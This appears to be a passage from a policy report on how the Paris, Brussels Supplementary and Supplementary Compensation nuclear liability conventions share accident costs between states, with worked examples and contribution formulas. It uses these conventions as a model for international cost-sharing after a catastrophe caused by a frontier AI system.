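# Sharing the cost of an AI catastrophe between states: the nuclear liability conventions as a model

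## Why states agreed to pay for each other's nuclear accidents

Nuclear liability law sets out who compensates the public when an accident at a reactor, a fuel factory or a waste store injures people or contaminates property. Each country writes its own, but since 1960 several treaties have made these national laws more alike. Two of them, the Brussels Supplementary Convention and the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage, also require each member state to contribute public money after an accident in any other member state, once the money that the operator and its own state must provide has run out. Swedish taxpayers could therefore help pay for an accident in Spain, and Canadian taxpayers for one in Romania.

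Governments rarely agree in advance to pay for accidents in other countries. They did so for nuclear accidents partly because they had limited how much the company running a plant could owe.

### What the operator owes

The treaties call this company the operator. Under the Paris Convention of 1960, the oldest of the group, a victim has to prove only that an incident at the operator's installation caused the damage, not that anyone was careless. Lawyers call this strict liability, and it has few exceptions. The current text appears in *Convention on Third Party Liability in the Field of Nuclear Energy* (2021), published by the Nuclear Energy Agency, the nuclear arm of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy market economies. Under that text, an operator is not liable if the incident resulted directly from armed conflict, hostilities, civil war or insurrection, and it owes nothing under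 the treaty for damage to its own plant. It is still liable if an earthquake caused the incident.

Channelling is the rule that victims can bring claims only against the operator. They cannot sue the firm that designed the reactor or the firm that supplied a faulty valve, even if one of them was to blame. The operator can recover its losses from such a firm only if a contract expressly allows it, though it can also pursue an individual who meant to cause the damage. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) gives two reasons for the rule in its 2020 explanatory texts, *The 1997 Vienna Convention on Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage*. The rule avoids complicated lawsuits over which company was at fault, and it frees suppliers and builders from buying their own insurance, so that insurers can concentrate their capacity on a single policyholder. There was also a commercial motive. According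 to the IAEA, foreign suppliers of fuel and equipment in the 1950s were reluctant to deliver to European plants while their own liability remained unclear and possibly unlimited.

The operator usually got a limit on its liability in return for carrying everyone's. The IAEA argues that the worst accident could cost more than any liability businesses had met before, and that operators could hardly find insurance for an unlimited sum. The preamble of the Paris Convention aims both to compensate victims adequately and to avoid hindering the peaceful nuclear industry.

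The early limits were low. The Paris Convention originally capped liability at 15 million Special Drawing Rights (SDRs), according to *Liability for Nuclear Damage*, an overview by the industry's trade body, the World Nuclear Association. The SDR is the International Monetary Fund's unit of account, valued against a basket of currencies. At the April 2026 rate of about US$1.40 per SDR, the cap was worth about US$21 million. Amendments that took effect in 2022 replaced it with a minimum of €700 million per incident, with lower minimums for low-risk installations and for transport. Member states may set a higher figure or no limit at all.

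Victims must also sue within thirty years of the incident for death or injury and within ten years for other damage. The IAEA describes these limits as a compromise between the interests of victims, whose cancers can appear decades after exposure, and those of insurers, who do not want to hold reserves for decades against claims they cannot estimate.

The operator must also carry insurance or other financial security up to the amount of its liability. If that security is unavailable or insufficient, the Installation State (the member state in whose territory, or under whose authority, the plant operates) must make up the difference, up to at least €700 million. Without the duty to insure, victims with a strict liability claim could recover only what the company's remaining assets would cover, and the accident may have ruined its main asset, the reactor.

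### The part above the limit

Suppose an accident does €2 billion of damage and the operator's liability is capped at €700 million. If a court divided the money in proportion to the claims, each victim would receive 35 cents per euro claimed. The victims would bear the remaining €1.3 billion unless someone else paid it, and the obvious candidate is the state that licensed the plant.

Abolishing the limit on an operator's liability gives victims only modest extra protection, because the operator's assets and insurance are still limited. The Paris Convention therefore lets states cap the financial security they require from an operator with unlimited liability. Above that cap, compensation depends on the company's own assets.

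The United States faced the same problem before the Paris Convention existed. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, recounts how American firms held back from nuclear power in the 1950s because one accident could exceed their resources, insurers could not predict the damage, and the federal government was unwilling to accept unlimited liability. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which required private insurance and added a federal guarantee above it. The World Nuclear Association, an industry body, argues that a country that has chosen nuclear power should act as its insurer of last resort. The industry has a financial stake in the question, and critics see such arrangements as a subsidy. Still, the arrangement makes some sense when the damage stays within the country, because the people who use the electricity are roughly the people at risk, and they elect the government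 that decides how much of the loss to cover.

### When the damage crosses a border

Many reactors stand close to a border, and wind can carry radioactive material across it. A purely national liability scheme deals poorly with transboundary damage, meaning damage outside the state where the accident began.

Suppose a nuclear accident contaminates a dairy farmer's pasture twenty kilometres inside the neighbouring country. He can sue at home, but the operator's money is across the border, where the courts may decline to enforce a foreign judgment. He can instead sue there, under a law he does not know, which might require him to prove fault or might favour residents when the money is shared out. If thousands of claimants sue in both countries, two sets of courts will be dividing one limited sum, and the IAEA warns that a fair division could then prove "insoluble". Even if he wins, the operator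 may already have paid out up to its liability limit. Any further compensation would then have to come from the other state's budget, which is controlled by a parliament he cannot vote for.

The Paris Convention settles most of this. Only the courts of the member state where the incident occurred can hear the claims, and that state must assign them all to one court. This will nearly always be a court in the Installation State, except when a shipment from one member state has an accident in another. The court applies its own national law to whatever the treaty leaves open, and it may not discriminate by nationality, domicile or residence. Every other member state has to enforce its judgments without reopening the merits. The farmer's own government may bring the case on his behalf if he consents.

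The Paris Convention gave foreign victims an equal claim on the operator's money, but it did not ensure that there would be enough. If the money ran out, they would share equally in the shortage. Many Paris states saw this early on. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Exposé des Motifs of the Brussels Supplementary Convention* (2020), their official commentary, records their view that the operator's funds might not cover the damage and that states should commit public funds on top.

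The states arranged the money in tiers, and victims draw on each tier only when the one below it is used up. The operator's money forms the first tier. Under the Brussels convention, the Installation State pays for the second and all members together pay for the third. The Convention on Supplementary Compensation has only two tiers, and all members together pay for the second. The shared tier is the one that all members pay for.

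States agreed to contribute to accidents they did not cause, at plants they did not license, partly because the arrangement is reciprocal. According to the commentary on the Brussels convention, the money should go only to victims in states that have agreed to take part, because it is public. A member's promise to pay for its neighbours therefore also protects its own residents if a neighbour's reactor fails. The promise is also cheap to make because it creates a contingent liability, meaning a sum that a state must pay only if a specified event happens. Under both conventions, contributions fall due after an accident, so a finance ministry can go for decades without spending anything on them.

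A state can contribute without admitting fault. The IAEA notes that the Vienna Convention, a related treaty, does not deal with states' responsibility towards each other. The Paris Convention likewise does not affect their rights under general international law. Governments that would have fought over blame could still agree on a payment that implied none. Some also wanted to protect their exports. The IAEA mentions that governments whose companies sold nuclear equipment abroad feared the consequences of an accident there, for their nationals and for themselves.

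States have objected to sharing for just as long. Tran describes disputes over whether careful countries should pay for mismanagement elsewhere, and whether countries with few or no reactors should help cover accidents in larger and riskier programmes. No treaty can remove these objections, but the two conventions weaken them through the contribution formula, which sets each member's part of the shared tier. Under both, a state that runs more nuclear power pays more. The formula measures this by thermal power, the heat output in megawatts that a reactor's licence allows. The Convention on Supplementary Compensation also bases a smaller portion on the UN rate of assessment, which is a state's percentage share of the United Nations regular budget and a rough measure of its ability to pay.

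### The treaties in order

| Treaty | Adopted | In force | What it added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Convention | 1960 | 1968 | Common rules on operator liability, mainly for Western Europe |
| Brussels Supplementary Convention | 1963 | 1974 | Public money above the operator's, including a shared tier, for Paris members that choose to join |
| Vienna Convention | 1963 | 1977 | Similar liability rules, open to states worldwide |
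| Convention on Supplementary Compensation | 1997 | 2015 | A shared tier open to any state, with or without reactors |
| Protocols to the Paris and Brussels conventions | 2004 | 2022 | Higher amounts, more victims and more kinds of damage |

The Paris and Vienna conventions are the base treaties. They set out who is liable and for how much, and they do not provide for joint payment by states. They long operated separately, so victims in a Vienna country had no claim under the Paris rules. A Joint Protocol of 1988, which followed the Chernobyl accident, connected the two for states that accept it.

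A state can join the Brussels Supplementary Convention only if it belongs to the Paris convention. A state that belongs to neither base treaty can join the Convention on Supplementary Compensation if its national law follows the same principles. According to the World Nuclear Association, thirteen states belonged to the Brussels convention and twelve to the Convention on Supplementary Compensation in April 2026.

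The 1997 convention and the 2004 protocols each took more than seventeen years after adoption to enter into force, even though governments had studied the nuclear industry's hazards for decades.

### The same gap for AI

Some writers on artificial intelligence want to borrow from this body of law. They worry that a system built by a frontier AI developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, might cause losses far beyond what the company could pay. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposes giving these developers much the same terms as nuclear operators, with strict, exclusive and limited liability, compulsory insurance, and government cover for the risks that insurers cannot take. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio had called for AI firms to buy nuclear-style insurance.

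Trout's proposal has no international layer. This is typical of the debate on AI liability, which Tran finds stays mainly within national systems, even though much of the harm may cross borders. A reactor accident starts at one site and spreads outwards, whereas a general-purpose model is used in many countries at once, inside products that other companies have built on it. Tran argues that an error in the underlying model can pass into all of these products. In one of the paper's examples, a firm in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on an American company's open model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the local firm's liability is fairly clear, but the American company's is unsettled.

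Tran's real example is a small one, in which an Australian mayor considered suing OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely linked him to a bribery scandal, but did not sue. It shows how awkward it can be to settle which court should hear a claim and which law applies, even with one claimant and one defendant. It does not show that a catastrophe is likely, and Tran acknowledges that specialists disagree about how probable catastrophic AI harm is and how it would happen. The reason to consider payment in advance is the size of the possible loss. The same was true of nuclear power in 1960, when the states that signed the Paris Convention acted before their own courts had dealt with a major civil nuclear accident.

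Suppose one country enacts Trout's scheme and one of its developers causes damage in forty others. The limit binds only that country's courts, so the developer could face further claims abroad that its insurance may not cover, and victims who have won valid judgments would compete for the same assets. The government guarantee raises the farmer's problem on a larger scale. Either the developer's home state pays foreigners with its taxpayers' money, which its legislature may well refuse to do, or each country absorbs the losses it suffers. Tran notes that countries with weak insurance markets and limited public capacity would be least able to absorb them.

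The nuclear conventions offer a third option, in which states agree in advance to share part of the loss. Tran mentions cooperation between states as a possible final guarantor for AI but deliberately does not design one. Could states share the cost of an AI catastrophe this way, and if so, what formula should they use to divide it?

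## The three tiers of the Brussels Supplementary Convention

The Brussels Supplementary Convention guarantees the victims of a nuclear accident in any member state up to €1.5 billion in total. The operator and its own government (the Installation State) pay the first €1.2 billion, and all the members together pay the last €300 million. The Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) describes the convention as based on "a strong bond of financial solidarity" between its parties, but they share only a fifth of the cost.

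### Who pays which part

Article 3 of the convention sets the order of payment for each accident. Its current wording comes from the *Protocol To Amend The Convention Supplementary To The Convention On Third Party* (2004).

The first tier comes from the operator's insurance or other financial security and is €700 million, or a higher amount if the operator's state has set one.

The second tier covers damage above the first tier, up to €1.2 billion, and comes from the Installation State's budget. The state's share shrinks as the operator's liability grows. If the state sets liability at the standard minimum of €700 million, it has to provide up to €500 million itself. If it makes operators liable and insured for €1 billion, its share falls to €200 million, and at €1.2 billion or more the operator's insurance covers the whole second tier. The state may have to pay more than €500 million for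 low-risk installations and transport, where the operator's liability can be as low as €70 million and €80 million respectively.

The third tier, from €1.2 billion to €1.5 billion, comes from the public funds of all members, including the Installation State. A formula based on thermal power and national income sets each member's share, and the tier grows when a new state joins.

This €300 million is not held in a standing fund. An analysis of the reform published by the NEA (2019) contrasts the arrangement with the international funds for oil spills, which call on their contributors regularly. The nuclear conventions had never been used, so a standing fund would have tied up capital and needed a permanent staff. With no past accident to draw on, the description of the procedure below relies on the treaty text and official commentary.

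### An accident with €1.4 billion of claims

Suppose an accident at a French reactor causes €1.4 billion of damage, all of it in member states, and France has set its operators' liability at the €700 million minimum. The operator's insurer pays €700 million, France pays €500 million, and all the members, including France, share the remaining €200 million. The other members therefore pay less than a seventh of the total.

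The accident happened in France, so French courts have jurisdiction and the French government runs the procedure. Under Article 10, it has to inform the other members as soon as the damage seems likely to exceed €1.2 billion, which may be long before claims reach that figure. The members must then agree without delay on a procedure for dealing with one another. Only France can call for the funds, and it alone pays them out, under its own rules. According to the Nuclear Energy Agency's commentary, a state could send the money directly to victims or pass it through the operator or the insurer. Victims bring a single claim for all three tiers.

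Under Article 6, the Paris Convention's time limits on claims also apply to the public money, so calls for funds could continue for decades. If the court sits in a country outside the euro, the exchange rate on the day of the accident sets the amounts in local currency, unless the members agree on another date.

The contributing states have little control over the bill. Article 10 obliges them to recognise the French court's judgments and any settlements that France makes under its own law. Up to €1.2 billion, a generous settlement costs only France and its operator. Above that, French taxpayers share the extra cost with the other members. A member that disputes its obligations can start negotiations. If these don't settle the dispute within six months, all the members meet to help resolve it. If it is still unresolved three months after that meeting, a party can take it to the European Nuclear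 Energy Tribunal, which a 1957 treaty created. A dispute that also concerns the Paris Convention follows that convention's own procedure.

Interest and legal costs are paid in addition to the three tiers. Under Article 3(g), whoever funds a tier also pays the interest and costs that the court awards on compensation from it. If the French court added simple interest of 4 per cent a year for five years to the €200 million, the members together would owe another €40 million. The €300 million therefore limits only compensation, so the members' total payments could exceed it.

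The members may be able to get some of their money back. Article 5 gives them the same narrow right of recourse that the operator has against suppliers and deliberate wrongdoers. France would bring the claim on behalf of the others. The earlier text of Article 5, in the OECD's *Convention of 31 January 1963 Supplementary to the Paris Convention* (2018), also let national law provide for recovering public money from an operator that was at fault, but the protocol removed that option.

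### When the court sits in another country

Now suppose the accident happens to a lorry carrying the French operator's spent fuel through Belgium, with the same €700 million of cover. Belgian courts have jurisdiction, so Belgium notifies the other members and calls for the shared money. Under Article 11, Belgium also advances the €500 million of the second tier, with interest and costs, and France reimburses Belgium. Victims therefore don't have to wait for the two governments to settle their accounts.

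France will eventually pay that €500 million, so Belgium has to consult it before adopting any new rules on the compensation. Belgium must also let France intervene in the court case and take part in settlement talks. Article 11 does not give these rights to states that pay only into the third tier.

More than one operator may be liable, for example if a ship carries fuel belonging to companies in two countries. Their governments then reimburse the state whose courts hear the case according to how much each operator contributed to the accident. Before the reform, governments split the second tier by the number of installations involved, which was easier to calculate but ignored how much each installation contributed to the damage. The Nuclear Energy Agency considers accidents with several liable operators unlikely. They might be more common with AI, where one product can combine models from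 several developers.

### Operators with money left

Article 9(c) requires the member states to pay once compensation reaches €1.2 billion, even if the operator still has insurance money or unlimited liability. This can seem odd, because taxpayers in other countries pay while a private company still could.

Under the older rule, by contrast, no member had to provide public money while any of the operator's funds remained. This favored states with low liability limits over those that demanded more of their operators, such as Germany, which makes its operators liable without limit. According to the NEA analysis, government experts adopted recommendations that "make fairly free with the texts" so that Germany could still benefit from the shared tier.

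Suppose a state requires its operators to carry €2 billion of insurance. If an accident causes €1.4 billion of damage, under Article 9(c) the insurer pays €1.2 billion and the members pay €200 million, while €800 million of insurance goes unused. If the damage is €3 billion, the insurer pays the first €1.2 billion, the members pay their full €300 million, and the insurer then pays its remaining €800 million, so victims receive €2.3 billion. If the operator's insurance had to be used up first, the members would pay nothing in either case, because €2 billion exceeds the convention's €1.5 billion total.

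The rule therefore costs the other members money in medium-sized accidents and helps victims in very large ones. The Nuclear Energy Agency defends it as a way to avoid "penalising" states with stricter insurance requirements. Without it, such a state would help pay for its neighbours' accidents but get nothing for its own.

### Who can claim

Under Article 2, the public money covers an accident only if the operator's installation is in a member state and serves peaceful purposes, and the courts of a member state have jurisdiction. If a shipment has an accident in a country that belongs to the Paris Convention but not to the Brussels one, victims in a Brussels state cannot draw on the shared tier, because a non-member's courts would otherwise decide how to spend the members' money.

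Victims must also have suffered the damage in a member state or in certain places at sea. These include ships flying a member's flag and aircraft on its register, according to NEA's *Brussels Convention Supplementary to the Paris Convention* (2022). A fishing boat under any flag can qualify if it suffers damage while fishing in a member's exclusive economic zone, the waters up to 200 nautical miles from the coast.

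These limits are narrower than those of the Paris Convention, which govern the first €700 million. If the dairy farmer across the border lives in a country that belongs to neither convention and has no reactors, he can claim on the operator's money but not on the public money. His claim still affects the members because it uses up some of the first tier. A state may extend the Paris rules to victims in more countries, but the other members do not have to fund those victims' claims unless they have agreed to the extension. An AI treaty with the same rule would leave out victims in every country that had not joined, which would be a bigger gap for a model with users worldwide than for a reactor.

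Governments cannot favour their own citizens among the victims who qualify. The Paris Convention lets states attach special conditions to compensation above €700 million, but Brussels members have given up that right for all three tiers. The shared money does not cover accidents at military installations. The state where the installation stands pays under its own law, though the members have declared that they will treat victims from all member states equally and will not limit compensation to less than €1.5 billion.

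### When the damage exceeds €1.5 billion

Article 8 gives victims a right to full compensation under national law. If the damage exceeds €1.5 billion, or seems likely to, a member state may set "equitable criteria" for dividing the available money. It could give priority to some kinds of claim, pay fixed sums, or pay everyone the same proportion of their claim. With €6 billion of damage and no money beyond the three tiers, a proportional division would give each victim 25 cents per euro. The criteria must apply to all three tiers. If a state sets none, the court divides the money under its national law.

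The revised Vienna Convention is stricter on this point and puts claims for death and injury first. According to the NEA, the negotiators of the Paris reform rejected the same rule because some governments thought it would breach the constitutional principle of equality, and others did not want to hold back money for illnesses that might appear years later. In a very large accident, whether a cancer patient is paid before a hotel owner will therefore depend on which country's court hears the case.

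### Whose debt the public money pays

Article 3(c) lets each state choose how its own law treats the public money. The state can make the operator liable for at least €1.5 billion and treat all three tiers as cover for that liability. Or it can set the operator's liability at a figure such as €700 million and provide the public money as separate compensation. In the French example, the operator would owe €1.4 billion under the first method and €700 million under the second, and its insurer would pay €700 million either way.

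Victims follow the same rules under both methods, so the choice should make little difference to them, though it could matter if other governments pay late. Under the first method, victims have a claim against the operator for the full amount, but Article 3(d) lets them enforce the public part only as the money arrives. They can collect no more than €1.2 billion until the third tier is paid. Without this rule, the operator would in effect be guaranteeing the payments of a dozen governments.

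### What the 2004 protocol changed

The old amounts were in SDRs and applied until the end of 2021. The euro equivalents below use the NEA analysis's rate of €1.20 per SDR.

| | Before the reform | Since 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's minimum | SDR 5 million (€6 million) | €700 million |
| Upper limit of the Installation State's tier | SDR 175 million (€210 million) | €1.2 billion |
| Upper limit of the shared tier | SDR 300 million (€360 million) | €1.5 billion |
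| Size of the shared tier | SDR 125 million (€150 million) | €300 million |
| Shared tier as part of the total | 42% | 20% |

The reform roughly quadrupled the total compensation available to victims but only doubled the shared tier, so states are jointly responsible for a much smaller proportion of the money. According to the NEA, one reason the shared tier grew less is that the new formula gives more weight to nuclear capacity. A larger shared tier would have been expensive for the countries with the most reactors.

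Many states had raised their operators' liability limits long before the minimum increased, so the new minimum had less effect than it seems to, though it looks like the most dramatic change. Where a state had followed a 1990 recommendation to set the limit at SDR 150 million or more, the Installation State had to provide at most SDR 25 million. In some countries the operator's liability was already high enough to eliminate the second tier.

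Marc Léger, who took part in the negotiations for France, explains in NEA's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 107* (2022) that the €700 million was based on what insurers had told the negotiators the market could cover. After the protocol was signed, the insurers disputed even that amount, objecting in particular to covering environmental damage and to the thirty-year period for injury claims, though they later agreed. The figure therefore reflects what companies could insure and is a poor guide to what a serious accident would cost.

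Léger regrets only that the text has no mechanism for adjusting the amounts. The revised Vienna Convention allows a two-thirds majority to adopt higher liability limits, which then bind the states that accept them. Changing the Brussels amounts requires every member to agree to the change and then ratify it. At 2 per cent inflation a year, the €300 million that governments agreed on in 2004 would have lost about 30 per cent of its value by the time it took effect.

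## The international fund of the Convention on Supplementary Compensation

The Convention on Supplementary Compensation guarantees the victims of a nuclear accident at least SDR 300 million, about US$420 million at the April 2026 rate. All the member states then add contributions, but nobody can know the total until an accident happens. Half of this shared money is normally set aside for victims outside the Installation State. Any state whose law meets certain conditions can join the convention.

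### Two tiers

Article III of the *1997 Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage* (unofficial copy, Centre for International Law, National University of Singapore, 1997) requires the Installation State to ensure that the first SDR 300 million is available, or a larger amount if it specified one before the accident. The state can choose where the money comes from. For example, a state that belongs to neither the Paris nor the Vienna Convention can make its operators liable for the whole amount, or limit their liability to SDR 150 million and pay the rest itself.

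All members, including the Installation State, pay for the second tier out of public funds.

Article XII also lets a state provide compensation beyond both tiers. The U.S. Department of State's *Convention on Supplemental Compensation for Nuclear Damage*, an article-by-article analysis, describes American compensation above SDR 300 million as a third tier. Foreign taxpayers could therefore help pay for the damage from an American accident before the American industry's own money ran out, much as they can under Article 9(c) of the Brussels convention.

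### A fund with no money in it

Like the Brussels shared tier, the second tier is only a promise to pay after an accident. The IAEA calls it an international fund, but the treaty does not create a fund with legal personality.

The size of the fund depends on which states are members on the day of the accident and how many reactors they have. Members contribute SDR 300 for each megawatt of thermal power, so a reactor of 3,000 MW adds SDR 900,000. They contribute a further 10 per cent, divided according to their UN rates of assessment. The fund grows by millions of SDR when a country with many reactors joins. It shrinks when a member closes reactors or withdraws, which requires a year's notice.

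The IAEA's web page *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage (CSC)* has a calculator that lets governments test different combinations of members. The agency warns that the calculator's results will not always be accurate.

The negotiators wanted a fund of at least SDR 300 million. According to the IAEA, their chairman first proposed SDR 350 per megawatt of nuclear capacity, based on a realistic guess at how many states would join early. Several delegations found this too high, and he lowered it to SDR 300 per megawatt. The treaty could enter into force only when at least five states with a combined 400,000 MW had joined. With that minimum capacity, the contribution formula gives SDR 132 million, though a cap on individual contributions can reduce this.

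### Calling for the money

The procedure after an accident is similar to the Brussels one. Under Articles VI and VII, the state whose courts have jurisdiction notifies the other members and asks for contributions as it needs them. Only that state pays them out. The other members must allow the transfers even if they have currency controls.

If victims need less than the full amount, Article III.3 reduces all contributions proportionally. Suppose the members could owe up to SDR 200 million in total, but only SDR 50 million of claims remain after the first tier. Each member then pays a quarter of its maximum.

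Article X lets any member intervene in the court case against the operator, while Article 11 of the Brussels convention gives this right only to the Installation State. Members must recognise the court's judgments, with three exceptions: fraud, lack of a fair hearing, and conflict with their own public policy or basic standards of justice. The Paris Convention has no such exceptions. Egypt tried to remove the public policy exception at the 1997 conference but did not win enough support.

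If members disagree about what they owe, any of them can take the dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice after six months. A state can opt out of both when it joins, and according to the U.S. Department of State analysis, the United States would do so. The other members would then be unable to use either to claim an unpaid American contribution.

The treaty also has a gap when an accident happens outside the Installation State. In the earlier example of a French operator's lorry in Belgium, the Brussels convention makes Belgium advance France's share of the money. The Convention on Supplementary Compensation has no such rule, and the IAEA finds the omission "difficult to understand". INLEX, an expert group the agency set up in 2003, interprets Article III as requiring the Installation State to send the money anyway.

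### Who can claim

Under Article V, the shared money covers damage in member states and in certain places at sea. On land, coverage depends on where the damage happened, so a tourist from a non-member country can claim for an injury suffered in a member state, but a member's citizen cannot claim for damage to a house in a non-member country. The rules at sea resemble the Brussels ones and cover members' ships, aircraft and nationals outside the territorial waters of non-members, and anyone fishing or extracting other resources in a member's exclusive economic zone.

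The Installation State may also exclude damage in non-member countries from the first tier, unless the Paris or Vienna Convention obliges it to cover that damage.

### The half reserved for victims abroad

Article XI splits the shared fund in half. Victims inside and outside the Installation State can claim on the first half. The second half is reserved for damage outside the Installation State that the first half has not covered.

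Suppose an accident causes SDR 1,200 million of damage, of which SDR 300 million is in neighbouring member states. The shared fund totals SDR 200 million, and the court divides each part of the money in proportion to the claims still unpaid.

| SDR million | Victims in the Installation State | Victims abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 900 | 300 |
| From a first tier of 300 | 225 | 75 |
| From the open half of the fund | 75 | 25 |
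| From the reserved half | 0 | 100 |
| Total received | 300 (33%) | 200 (67%) |
| Total if the first tier is 600 | 600 (67%) | 200 (67%) |

Because of the reserve, victims abroad recover twice as large a share of their losses as victims at home. Every victim would otherwise recover 42 per cent.

In the last row, the Installation State has specified SDR 600 million or more and makes it available without discrimination. Article XI.2 then removes the reserve, and all victims share the whole fund. This gives states with reactors a reason to provide more money themselves, which also helps the other members, because they pay nothing until the damage exceeds the higher amount.

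Victims abroad do not always gain from this. If only SDR 100 million of the damage were abroad, the reserve would pay those victims in full, whereas a first tier of SDR 600 million with no reserve would cover 67 per cent of their losses, the same share as for everyone else.

INLEX suggests that a Brussels member joining the treaty could declare the €700 million minimum of the revised Paris Convention and so remove the reserve. At the IAEA's exchange rate for May 2020, however, SDR 600 million was about €740 million, so a state would have had to declare slightly more than €700 million.

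It is less clear what happens to the reserved half when victims abroad do not need all of it. According to the U.S. Department of State's analysis, the rest becomes available to victims in the Installation State, while the IAEA describes the reserved half as exclusively for damage abroad. If an accident caused no damage abroad, victims could draw on the whole fund under the American interpretation but only half under the IAEA's.

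The drafting history partly supports the IAEA's view. An earlier Danish and Swedish proposal would have transferred unused money from one half to the other after ten years, but the final text has no such clause. Still, the text does not rule out a transfer, and a court might hesitate to leave victims unpaid while half the fund went uncollected.

According to the IAEA, damage beyond the Installation State's territorial sea also counts as damage abroad. Owners of that state's own fishing boats could therefore claim on the half of the fund reserved for such damage if their boats were contaminated there.

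### Why states without reactors would join

The reserve came out of a dispute over who would benefit from the fund. After Chernobyl, governments wanted a system like the Brussels one but open to all states. States without reactors had little reason to pay for it, because most of the victims of a typical accident would live in the Installation State. Some states with reactors did not want to pay for accidents in countries with lower safety standards.

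The United States proposed using the fund only for damage abroad. Some states with reactors objected that this would break the rule against discrimination between victims and might violate their constitutions. Others replied that the rule applied to the operator's liability and did not have to cover extra public money. The governments compromised by reserving half of the fund for damage abroad. At the 1997 conference, Belgium proposed removing any distinction based on where the damage happened, but the conference did not adopt the proposal.

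A state with no nuclear installations will not normally be the Installation State, so its residents can claim on both halves of the fund if a foreign reactor contaminates its territory. It contributes only to the small part of the fund that depends on UN rates, and it contributes nothing if it pays the minimum UN rate. If the dairy farmer's country joined, he could claim public money that he could not claim under the Brussels convention.

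Even so, some governments thought states without reactors should not pay at all. New Zealand proposed exempting them, and the conference rejected this by 19 votes to 18, with 21 abstentions. Under an AI treaty, most countries would be in New Zealand's position, because few have frontier AI developers. A reserve for victims abroad might persuade countries without such developers to join, but it would not settle whether they should contribute.

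### Joining through the Annex

A state that belongs to neither the Paris nor the Vienna Convention can join if it declares that its law complies with the treaty's Annex. The Annex sets out the basic rules of nuclear liability, including strict liability, channelling, compulsory insurance and a time limit for claims. A state without nuclear installations needs only the laws required to carry out its obligations under the treaty. A state with nuclear power plants must also belong to the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety. This requirement partly answers the worry about safety standards.

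The Annex requires less than the revised Vienna Convention, which makes it easier for states to join. Victims normally have ten years to bring a claim, even for cancer, and a court does not have to give priority to injuries over property. The operator is not liable for an accident caused directly by an exceptional natural disaster, unless national law makes it liable. Article II limits the treaty to damage for which an operator is liable, so victims of such an accident would apparently get no money from the shared fund either. After the Fukushima accident, INLEX recommended that states with nuclear installations make compensation available for nuclear damage caused by natural disasters.

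The United States could not meet even these rules, because American law does not use channelling. Victims there can sue a supplier, although the cover required under the Price-Anderson Act pays for whoever is liable. The negotiators considered American membership essential to a large enough fund, so they wrote an exception. Article 2 of the Annex accepts a national law that already provided three things on 1 January 1995:

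- strict liability for substantial damage outside the site;
- cover for anyone else who is liable;
- at least SDR 1 billion for an accident at a power plant.

According to the IAEA, only American law appears to have met these conditions. The exception would not apply if a foreign operator's shipment had an accident in waters off the American coast that the Price-Anderson Act does not cover. American courts would then have to apply the Annex, including channelling. An AI treaty could face pressure to make a similar exception if one country hosted most of the developers and its law differed from everyone else's.

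All members, however they join, must accept the same minimum first tier, the same rules on jurisdiction and the same list of types of damage. The list includes injury, property damage, environmental clean-up and the cost of preventing an imminent release. For most types other than injury and property damage, the extent of compensation depends on the law of the court hearing the case, so the same accident could cost the contributing states more in one country than in another.

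### Which courts hear the claims

Under Article XIII, the courts of the member state where the accident happens have exclusive jurisdiction. This includes accidents in its exclusive economic zone, if the state notified the IAEA of the zone beforehand. Coastal states wanted this rule because ships carrying nuclear material pass their shores, and they feared a foreign court might define the damage too narrowly.

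If the accident happens outside every member state, or nobody can be certain where it happened, the Installation State's courts hear the claims. An AI treaty might need a rule for uncertain locations much more often than the Convention does.

The same rule helps victims when a shipment has an accident in a country that has not joined. Under the Brussels convention, they can lose access to the shared money if a non-member's courts have jurisdiction. Under the Convention on Supplementary Compensation, the Installation State's courts hear the case and the members still pay. However, if the other country belongs to the same base treaty as the Installation State, its courts may have jurisdiction under that treaty, and the obligations under the two treaties then conflict. The negotiators considered letting states exclude such accidents, but dropped the idea after Ireland objected that victims in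 other member states would lose their compensation.

### How it differs from the Brussels convention

| | Brussels Supplementary Convention | Convention on Supplementary Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Total available | €1.5 billion | At least SDR 300 million, plus a shared tier of variable size |
| Shared tier starts at | €1.2 billion | SDR 300 million, or a higher amount that the Installation State has specified |
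| Size of the shared tier | €300 million, rising when a state joins | Depends on the members and their reactors on the day of the accident |
| Who can join | Members of the Paris Convention | Any state that belongs to the Paris or Vienna Convention or complies with the Annex |
| Treatment of victims | The same in all three tiers, wherever in the member states they suffer damage | Half of the shared tier is for damage abroad, unless the Installation State provides SDR 600 million or more |

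Governments can plan around the total compensation available under the Brussels Supplementary Convention, but only states that accept the Paris Convention's rules can join. The Convention on Supplementary Compensation is open to far more states, but none of them can know the total in advance.

A state can belong to both the Convention on Supplementary Compensation and the Brussels Supplementary Convention, but it might then have to contribute twice to compensation for the same accident. The revised Brussels convention lets its members use their shared tier of funds to meet their obligations under the Convention on Supplementary Compensation only if all of them have joined that treaty.

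## How the two treaties divide the bill

Under both treaties, richer states and states with more reactors pay more. The two formulas weight these factors differently, and only the Convention on Supplementary Compensation limits what its largest members can owe. An example with five invented states shows the effect on each state's bill.

| State | Thermal power of its reactors (MW) | UN rate of assessment | GDP (€ trillion) |
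|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300,000 | 22% | 20 |
| B | 90,000 | 7% | 4 |
| C | 30,000 | 3% | 2 |
| D | none | 1% | 1 |
| E | none | 0.001% (the minimum) | close to zero |

A large reactor has a thermal power of about 3,000 MW, so A has the equivalent of a hundred of them.

### The Brussels formula

Members of the Brussels convention pay 35 per cent of the shared tier in proportion to their gross domestic product (GDP) and 65 per cent in proportion to the thermal power of the reactors on their territory. The rule is in Article 12, and its current wording comes from the *Protocol To Amend The Convention Supplementary To The Convention On Third Party*. In symbols, the contribution of a state *i* is

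Bᵢ = T × (0.35 × Gᵢ / G + 0.65 × Pᵢ / P)

Here T is the size of the shared tier, €300 million. Gᵢ is the state's GDP and G is the members' combined GDP. Pᵢ and P are the corresponding figures for thermal power.

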